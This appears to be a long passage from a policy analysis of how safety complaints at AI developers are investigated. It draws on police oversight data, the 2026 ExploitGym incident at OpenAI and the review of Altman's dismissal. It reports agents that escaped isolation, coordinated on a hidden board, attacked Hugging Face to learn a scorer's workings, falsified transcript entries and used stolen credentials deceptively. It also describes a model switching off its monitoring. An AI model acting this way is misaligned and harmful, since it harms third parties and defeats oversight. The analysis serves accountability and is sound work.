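Albuquerque had outside investigators and a citizen board that reviewed outcomes and heard appeals. If outside review alone raises the odds by 78%, a city with both should see at least as large an increase. The estimate for Albuquerque was much lower, which is another reason to doubt the 78% figure.

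The case for outside investigation therefore rests more on reasoning than on these figures. Suppose an internal investigator handling the engineer's complaint collects the drafts of the safety report, interviews the manager, and concludes that the manager honestly thought the test was unreliable. The investigator never asks for the manager's messages, one of which mentions delaying the release. An outside reviewer who receives the file would find that the conclusion follows from the evidence in it, while an outside investigator could have asked for the messages.

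A reviewer could notice the gap, but could demand the messages only if they had the power to order more work. If they could only accept or reject the conclusion, they might well accept it.

Outside investigators also have weaknesses. The Council on Criminal Justice finds that members of civilian boards often lack investigative training, and that many boards have limited access to police records and cannot compel officers to testify. Even a fully independent investigator will sustain few complaints without access to the decisive records. Internal affairs can order an officer to answer questions, and a developer's compliance team can usually search the company's messages without asking permission. Outside review of an internal investigation preserves this access because insiders still collect the evidence.

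### Review boards with lower sustain rates

An older and much larger study, *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman, 2006), points the other way. It used a national survey covering 496 large city police departments, about a fifth of which had a civilian complaint review board. In 2002, departments with boards sustained 6% of complaints about force, compared with 11% in departments without them.

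Departments with boards sustained a smaller share of complaints but received many more of them, 11.9 for every 100 officers compared with 6.6. A department of 1,000 officers would therefore have received about 119 complaints with a board and 66 without one. At the two sustain rates, it would have sustained about seven in either case, so the lower rate does not by itself show that the boards protected the police.

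One explanation is that boards make it easier to complain. People who would not have walked into a police station send the board a form, and many of these extra complaints are weak or impossible to prove. The sustain rate then falls even though investigators find as much misconduct as before. If so, the lower rate is harmless, and the extra complaints may help the department notice patterns.

The same figures could also mean that the department is missing true complaints. It received nearly twice as many complaints and still sustained only seven, though some of the extra ones were presumably true.

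The gap between departments with and without boards may mostly reflect a difference between very large departments and the rest. Departments with at least 1,000 officers sustained 6% of force complaints, while those with 500 to 999 officers sustained 15%. Departments with boards received an average of 158 complaints each, compared with 18 for the others, so they were clearly larger.

Departments with boards cleared officers less often than departments without them. Where a board existed, 41% of complaints ended with a finding that the incident had not happened or that the officer had acted properly, compared with 57% elsewhere. Departments with boards more often concluded that they could not tell, in 42% of cases compared with 25%.

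Hickman also found that departments that let complainants appeal sustained 14% of force complaints, compared with 6% for departments that did not, and received slightly fewer complaints per officer. An appeal is a kind of review, though not always by outsiders. The result therefore supports the idea that investigators do better work when somebody may check it. But departments that required an investigator from outside the accused officer's chain of command sustained 7%, compared with 12% for departments without such a rule. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that commanders are lenient, although department size could again explain the difference.

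None of these national figures deserves much weight. *National Data on Citizen Complaints About Police Use of Force* (Hickman and Poore, 2015) examined the survey's complaint data from 2003 and 2007 and concluded that the data had serious measurement flaws and were not a valid basis for comparing departments.

### What a sustain rate can show

More recent figures from California are just as hard to interpret. Police agencies there decided 13,038 complaints in 2025 and sustained 1,206 (9.25%), according to *Civilian Complaints*, a July 2026 draft chapter from the Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board. The agencies sustained 14 of 1,778 complaints of profiling by race or another part of a person's identity, or less than 1%.

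Like the dismissal rates of corporate committees, these sustain rates cannot show how often the decisions were wrong, though many people would guess that the rates are too low. A sustain rate of 10% could mean that 10 out of 100 complaints were true and investigators found them all, or that 40 were true and they found a quarter.

In general, the sustain rate depends on three unknown quantities:

sustain rate = (share of complaints that are true × share of true complaints that investigators sustain) + (share that are false × share of false complaints that investigators sustain)

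The share of complaints that investigators sustain can rise because investigators got better, because people brought stronger complaints, or because investigators blamed more innocent people. The last possibility matters when outsiders are watching, because an investigator who fears criticism for being too lenient may sustain a doubtful complaint. If 10 of 100 complaints are true and investigators sustain all of them plus 7 false ones, the rate is 17%, which looks like an improvement on the accurate rate of 10%.

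The number of sustained complaints can move in the opposite direction from the rate. In California the number rose from 696 in 2022 to 1,069 in 2023, while the rate fell from about 8.7% to 6.9%, because agencies decided nearly twice as many complaints. Oakland's police may account for some of the change, since a cyberattack kept them from reporting in time in 2022 and 2024. In 2025 the department reported 1,987 complaints, about 12% of the state's total.

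The percentage of complaints sustained also depends on the denominator. Portland's 18 sustained complaints in 2006 were 38% of those that received a full investigation, but only about 2.5% of the number the public made that year. A developer could truthfully publish whichever percentage suited it.

Published categories can also be misleading. Ba and colleagues read investigation files from Philadelphia and found that 36% of the complaints listed publicly as "departmental violations" alleged serious matters such as theft or an improper search. Anyone using the public categories to work out how often the city sustained such serious complaints would have missed these cases.

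California uses four outcomes for complaints against police officers, three of which show why a complaint was rejected. "Sustained" means that the evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not. "Exonerated" means that the officer's conduct clearly broke no law or policy, "unfounded" means that the allegation was clearly untrue, and "not sustained" means that investigators could not prove or disprove it. A company that uses only "sustained" and "not sustained" gives the same label to a manager it has proved innocent and one whose case it could not resolve.

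Agencies called 84% of the profiling complaints unfounded and only 7.5% not sustained, meaning that investigators could not tell whether the allegation was true. Profiling usually depends on why an officer stopped somebody, and a motive is hard to disprove. Some allegations may have been easy to reject, for instance if the officer could not see the driver before the stop, but one would expect many more to be not sustained.

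The engineer's complaint also depends on a motive. If a developer concluded that nearly all such complaints were clearly untrue, outsiders would have good reason to ask how it knew.

An overall rate may also hide differences between complainants. Terrill and Ingram found that allegations by Black complainants had 43% lower odds of being sustained than those by white complainants, after adjusting for the city and the type of allegation. They could not tell whether investigators were biased or the complaints differed in strength. At an AI developer, the relevant comparison would be between complaints from contractors or junior staff and those from senior researchers.

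The most direct way to interpret a sustain rate is to reinvestigate some of the rejected complaints. Suppose a developer correctly sustains 10 of 100 complaints, and an outsider reinvestigates a random 30 of the 90 it rejected. If 10 of those 30 prove to be true, about 30 of the 90 probably are. The developer would then have found 10 of about 40 true complaints, or roughly a quarter.

If the outsider finds no true complaints among the 30, the company has probably missed few. If nine of the 90 were true, a random sample of 30 would miss all nine only about 2% of the time. But the outsider has to go back to the original evidence, because rereading the company's file would repeat any mistake the company made in choosing what to collect.

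### Applying the police evidence to an AI developer

The eight-city study covers only complaints from the public, while the engineer works for the company. Portland's records suggest that who complains makes a large difference. From 2002 to 2006, the police sustained at least one allegation in 75% of the investigations that began with a complaint from a police employee or another government agency, compared with 20% of those that began with a complaint from the public.

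People inside an organisation can see its records and know its rules, and many will complain only when they are fairly sure. A developer that sustained 10% of complaints from its users might be doing a good job, but the same rate for complaints from its own safety staff would need explaining. Still, many of Portland's internal complaints may have come from supervisors, whom a department has good reason to take seriously, whereas an engineer at an AI developer is complaining about somebody more powerful.

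A developer may also receive too few serious complaints for a percentage to be informative. If it gets eight in a year, one decision changes the sustain rate by more than 12 percentage points. An outsider could re-examine all eight instead.

The idea that investigators work harder when they expect a review probably transfers best from police departments to AI developers, because it depends on ordinary incentives. But the effect could be weaker at a developer. Internal affairs investigators deal with the same civilian board every month and learn what it will reject. A compliance officer who handles one serious safety complaint a year, with a different reviewer each time, has less chance to learn this and less reason to worry about the reviewer's opinion.

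Review could work better at a developer than in a police department in one respect, because more of the evidence is in files. A reviewer who can search the original files could find the message about delaying the release even if the investigator had overlooked it. A reviewer who sees only the investigator's summary would have no advantage over a police board.

Harm complaints are different because finding the cause can require testing the model. A reviewer who only reads the company's account can check whether the reasoning makes sense, but not whether the tests would give the same results again. For these complaints, outside investigators, or reviewers who can run their own tests, have a much stronger advantage than we would expect from the police figures.

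Sustain rates are the wrong measure for complaints about matters of judgment, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether to sustain them. A record of what each reviewer thought would be more informative.

Using outsiders may not make the public trust the result, either. *Does Civilian Oversight Impact Police Legitimacy* (2025) tested this with a survey experiment about police misconduct cases. Civilian review boards made the process seem fairer to some people, particularly those who already had a low opinion of the police, but did not generally increase the perceived legitimacy of the police. When a board disagreed with the police chief, trust in both could fall. An AI developer that appoints an outside reviewer should expect a similar risk if the reviewer contradicts its chief executive. This would be uncomfortable for the company, but a reviewer who never disagreed with it would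 be of little use.

The choice between review and investigation should also depend on whom the complaint is about. If the engineer's complaint concerns one manager, a compliance team with no tie to that manager can collect the evidence, and an outsider can check its work. If executives ordered the omission, the compliance team would be investigating people it reports to. A reviewer would then have to question whether each file was complete, so it would be simpler to have outsiders collect the evidence from the start.

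## Setting the scope, access and terms of an outside investigation

Outside investigators who gather the evidence themselves still need the company to give them access. They and the company must agree on which events they may examine, which records they will see and what they may publish, and any of these terms can change the findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated OpenAI together in the summer of 2026. They published many of their terms alongside their results, so readers can see how some of them affected the findings.

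### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

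Hugging Face concluded that the agents had wanted the answers to their test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they got by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hiding the answer keys better would not have removed their motive.

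### Dates and questions

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. It said agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The investigators' own analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

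These dates suit an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but they are too narrow for one of how OpenAI lost control of its agents. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins with a message that an agent left in May. It ends with agents gaining administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July, six days after the agreed period ended.

Six of the seven agreed questions concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was useful, even though a developer might welcome the question because a yes shifts some of the blame to a flawed test. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs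 are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

Leaving a question out of an investigation does more harm than letting the company add one, which takes up some time but leaves the other answers intact. The investigators did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were.

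The limit on questions could exclude an event that fell within the permitted dates. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test attacked Hugging Face. The investigators could describe what the agents did in June, but could not assess whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the run.

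Another OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July apparently did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Someone investigating a safety complaint would want to know who saw each warning, whom they told, and why the tests continued. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, but outsiders have only its account of them.

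Many safety complaints would raise questions that the August terms excluded. According to The Straits Times, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about inadequate security. Because their complaint was about safeguards, investigators working under those terms could not have told them whether they were right, no matter how long the investigators stayed.

### Time, money and access

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's policy is not to take payment for such work, and OpenAI did not pay for it. But OpenAI provided free credits for running its models, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

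The investigators needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, each recording what one agent did and what it wrote while reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. The whole analysis used roughly $300 in credits per transcript.

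Investigators do not profit from computing credits, so credits threaten their independence less than a fee does. But a company that supplies the computing also controls how much analysis outsiders can do. OpenAI at first capped the investigators at 40 million tokens a minute, and raised the cap to 400 million by the last visit at their request. An analysis that took an hour under the final cap could have taken ten hours under the first, a large part of a two-day visit.

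The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. Relying on requests works only when outsiders know what to ask for, and they might not think to request something like the manager's message about delaying the release.

The investigators also could not run the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the test with changes, such as using only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated.

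### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to find out how the attack worked, but a poor way to find out how many agents joined, because the set probably contains too few agents that saw the message board and did something else.

In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators asked how it had built its datasets, and in their second they noted gaps. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It found the 1,196 with a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. Outsiders can check a rule like this more easily than a company's judgement about which transcripts are relevant.

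The larger set helped the investigators better estimate how many agents had joined. Of 533 agents that were already on the board well before the attack and still active during it, more than 90% quickly took part. The last visit also let the investigators correct a basic mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. It was usually the name of an agent that, while active, had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

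To check how complete the new data were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript behind each one. They concluded that agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for this check, because if agents outside the data had written 5% of the messages, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 1%.

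The transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a bit over 90%. Agents had also exchanged some messages elsewhere, which a sample from one board cannot reveal. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents had sent through the same internal system. That estimate was consistent with the investigators' understanding, but they did not examine it carefully.

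An investigator could use the same check on the engineer's complaint. The computing system's log should list every test run, so the investigator could pick 100 runs from it at random and see whether each one appears in the file the company handed over. The investigator would miss any runs that somebody had also deleted from the log.

### Falsified records and an AI analyst that had taken part

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Although the agents had been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, the investigators were reading the same records. Every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

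The agreed dates made this problem worse. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them change or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July. Leaving out those days cast some doubt on evidence from the agreed period.

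The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which other copies of the model had taken part. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

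Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A rival developer's model would have had less of a conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights, running on OpenAI's premises, might have avoided both problems. The investigators could then have compared its summaries with Sol's and read the original passages where the two disagreed.

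In-house investigators are likely to face the same difficulty. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish a general description of their scope and terms. It could remove any other non-public information from their report, and when it did, the two sides tried to agree on words to describe what was missing. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without such a description.

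The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators marked the passages they had to paraphrase, so readers can see where some of the quotations were removed. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model.

Visible cuts are much better than hidden ones because readers know where to be careful. But the company under investigation still decided what was too sensitive to publish. If the investigators had disagreed with an important cut, their main remedy would have been to say so at the top of the report.

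OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their position resembles that of a law firm that hopes for more work from the company it is investigating.

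This kind of influence matters most where the facts leave room for interpretation. A softer tone has little effect on a count of 700 agents, but it could substantially change a finding about blame, because readers will draw different conclusions from "missed a warning" and "ignored a warning".

### What METR had proposed

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's summary of the proposal describes a much larger investigation than the one that followed.

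| | METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
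| Training | Search the training data for causes and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Excluded |
| Worse behaviour in other circumstances | Included | Excluded |
| Planned remedies | Assess whether they would fix the causes | Excluded |

METR had accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard the August work was a good first stage, but it would not adequately replace a full investigation.

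OpenAI itself examined some of what the outside investigation did not cover. It found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. It also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to cheat in its cybersecurity tests.

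These findings are important, and some are unflattering. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review. It had also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help validate its understanding of what the models did on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. Neither arrangement is an outside check on why training produced such a model, which anyone would need to know to judge whether it could happen again.

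### Whether this was a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outside investigators access while its own investigation was still under way, showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when they found the data incomplete. The findings embarrassed OpenAI because they showed a far larger and better-organised attack than the public had known about. The investigators also listed what they had not examined, so anyone who read the whole report could avoid overestimating it.

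Critics, including commenters on online forums, have argued that OpenAI dictated the terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, could edit the text, supplied the computing power, and could decline to invite the same investigators back. The critics also thought the team was too small for an incident of this size. Some praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI.

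The investigators' account of what the agents did is believable because the investigators checked their data for gaps and published findings that OpenAI had little reason to like. But their report isn't evidence either way about whether OpenAI's managers behaved responsibly, because the terms of the investigation excluded that question.

The word "independent" can hide this distinction. When California sued OpenAI over its safeguards in November, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, which included publishing independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The August report supports a claim of openness, but not a claim that the safeguards were adequate.

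A precedent also depends on what the company does next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four outside groups, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover matters such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. One of the groups, the research organisation Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

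OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

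### What a state can compel

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI has replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the state's claims.

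The state has asked about matters that the August terms left out. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been discovered only recently. Even so, the figures suggest that the July attack was part of a broader pattern, a possibility that Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to ask about.

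A government's questions can be much wider. In *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued in August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office demanded all documents about the July attack and the testing that led to it, as well as documents about any other unauthorised intrusion by OpenAI's models. OpenAI must supply every draft of each document. If it has destroyed one, it must state who did so, when, how and why. It must list anything it withholds as legally privileged, and the people who compile the response must sign an affidavit.

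The office also told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents. This demand would cover complaints like the engineer's, which the August investigation did not look for. It could also expose people who had complained in confidence. A state could reduce that risk by first asking for the complaints with names removed, then requesting the names only of people it needed to interview.

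Legal power does not guarantee access. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) records that Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. The state alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had responded to the state's subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state had received less in about seven weeks than Wijk and colleagues received by agreement in under three. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

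A company has good reason to be more open with researchers who admire its cooperation than with a prosecutor who may sue. The lawsuit means California doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's openness, because it can ask a judge to order the company to hand over evidence and let lawyers question witnesses under oath. But that may take years, and the lawyers will look for evidence of violations rather than the technical cause. The federal body that Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create could compel evidence without having to win a lawsuit. Until such a body exists, outsiders who want to investigate quickly will usually have to negotiate with the company.

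### Terms to settle before work starts

Investigators have the most bargaining power before they begin, when the company wants to announce that it has invited them. Suppose the developer in the engineer's case offers an outsider one week to determine whether the safety report describes its tests accurately. The outsider checks every test in the report, finds no errors and answers yes, but the report leaves out the test that went badly.

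Better terms would cover the period from the first run of that test to the present. The investigator would examine whether anyone left out a relevant result, who decided to, and what that person believed. The investigator could search the drafts and messages, including those of the executive who approved the release. The developer could remove trade secrets from the published report, but not the fact that the model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 200 runs.

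| Term | What to agree | What an omission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start before the first known warning and continue until someone has secured the evidence | Nobody examines early warnings or later tampering |
| Questions | Include what staff knew, how they responded and whether safeguards worked | The report explains what the model did but not what the company did |
| New leads | Let investigators add questions and extend the dates | The company can refuse to let them pursue what they discover |
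| Preservation | Save logs, drafts, messages and the models themselves at once | Investigators cannot recover what staff or AI agents delete |
| Records | Allow direct searches, or let investigators write the rule for selecting records | The company's idea of what is relevant shapes the findings |
| Completeness | Check random samples against a full log, and have the person who collected the records sign for them | Missing evidence goes unnoticed |
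| Models | Provide secure access to every model involved | Investigators cannot test their explanations |
| Interviews | Let investigators choose whom to interview, without managers present, and ban retaliation | Employees who gave warnings may stay silent |
| Time and computing | Match both to the volume of material, and let investigators choose their AI tools | They read too little, or depend on a model with a conflict |
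| Payment and ties | Disclose fees, credits, past work and any discussion of future work | Readers cannot judge the investigators' incentives |
| Redaction | Limit the permitted reasons, mark every cut and name an outsider to settle disputes | The company can remove embarrassing facts by calling them confidential |
| Publication | Guarantee the right to publish the findings, the terms and any refusals | The company can bury the report or overstate what it covered |

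Few developers will accept every term, and some refusals are reasonable. A company may have to restrict access to a dangerous model or protect a customer's private data. Investigators can accept many such limits if they keep the right to disclose them, because readers can then discount the findings accordingly. If the company insists on keeping the limits secret, the investigators should turn the job down.

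## Publishing the findings and acting on them

A good investigation can still leave a safety complaint unresolved if the company publishes too little for anyone to check, or publishes a finding but doesn't act on it. OpenAI's review of Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal illustrates the first problem. Most of the evidence on the second comes from police departments.

### The review of Altman's dismissal

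On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as directors. It announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November the company agreed to take both men back under a largely new board.

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee a review. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale. Over the next three months, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, some with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined management problems that people had raised with the old board and others that it found itself.

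On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, about 400 words long. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and Altman became a director again. OpenAI announced reforms the same day, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

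Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal, which would help them under Delaware's test of independence, but they joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the two directors were chosen in close conversation with Altman. Some contact was probably unavoidable, since Altman was unlikely to return to a board he could not accept. But that contact gave Altman, the subject of the review, some influence over who would judge him, and a Delaware court would want to know how much.

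The timing also put pressure on the committee. OpenAI had agreed to rehire Altman 17 days before it announced its choice of law firm, and he ran the company throughout the review. Removing him would have restarted a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff a few months earlier. Even directors with no tie to Altman would have found it hard to recommend removing him.

### What readers of the summary could check

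The old board's main accusation was that Altman had not been candid with it. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement accurately described its reasons. Outsiders can learn from this that the directors meant what they wrote, but not whether they were right about Altman.

WilmerHale also listed concerns that had not led to the dismissal: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

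The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is similarly narrow. A board can dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, but very little conduct would oblige it to. The finding could fit either a clash of personalities or a pattern of misleading directors that a different board might have thought serious enough to remove him.

| What OpenAI published | What outsiders would have needed to check it |
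|---|---|
| Dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents | A list of witnesses, any refusals, and how the firm chose the documents |
| The firm examined issues raised with the old board | The issues, with the evidence and a finding on each |
| The old board described its reasons accurately | Whether Altman had in fact misled the directors |
| Safety concerns did not cause the dismissal | What the directors told WilmerHale about safety |
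| Altman's conduct did not mandate removal | What he did, and what would have mandated removal |

News coverage made the result sound firmer than it was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported in its first sentence that Altman was cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", but its headline left out that qualification. The article also attributed the result to "a report", and many readers would have assumed that OpenAI was keeping a long document private. The headline of Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) focused instead on the loss of trust.

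The gaps mattered within three months. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, made a safety complaint in a podcast interview, saying he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims, and that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

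Toner's claim and WilmerHale's finding could both be true. A director might think a product was safe enough and still want to dismiss a chief executive who had misdescribed how the company tested it. Outsiders had only the summary, so they had to choose whom to believe. A full report could have listed each statement the directors thought was false and what the lawyers found when they checked it.

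### What came out later

Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale produced no written report. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about the article, Farrow said the findings were shared only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the long reports that WilmerHale's lawyers had published on the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

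That comparison shows that such a firm can publish a detailed report when its client wants one. But Enron and WorldCom had both gone bankrupt before their reports were finished, so they had much less to lose from candour than OpenAI, a growing company whose chief executive had just returned.

Other documents have since become public. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker article as saying that memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever, amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". OpenAI's 2024 summary did not mention any memos, so outsiders could not tell whether WilmerHale had thought them accurate, exaggerated or irrelevant.

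Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move towards for-profit status also forced some disclosure. In July 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). In October, another judge upheld an order for Sutskever to produce a memo about Brockman that the old board had read before dismissing Altman (MLex, 2025). At the trial in May 2026, former directors testified under oath and criticised Altman's honesty (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026).

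The trial did not settle whether those directors were right. The jury sided with OpenAI after about two hours, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the company's defence was that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. A competitor's lawsuit on a different question, two and a half years after the events, is a poor substitute for a published report.

Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what the jury could hear about WilmerHale's review. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. OpenAI also could not describe the review's scope or nature to strengthen its case, because that would have required a "mini-trial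 on the investigation itself". She saw no basis for admitting the company's press release about the results.

The judge did not criticise WilmerHale's work, and she had to follow rules of evidence that do not bind the public. But her reasoning also applies outside court. A company that cites an investigation as proof of its good conduct asks people to rely on work they cannot examine, and they cannot infer from the investigating firm's reputation which questions it asked.

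### Why lawyers may advise against a written report

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise discourage such conversations and be less able to obey the law.

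Privilege protects communications with a lawyer, but not the facts discussed in them. In the engineer's case, a plaintiff could not make the company hand over the lawyer's notes from interviewing the manager. But the plaintiff could question the manager under oath about why the 12 bad runs were missing from the safety report, and could demand the original test logs.

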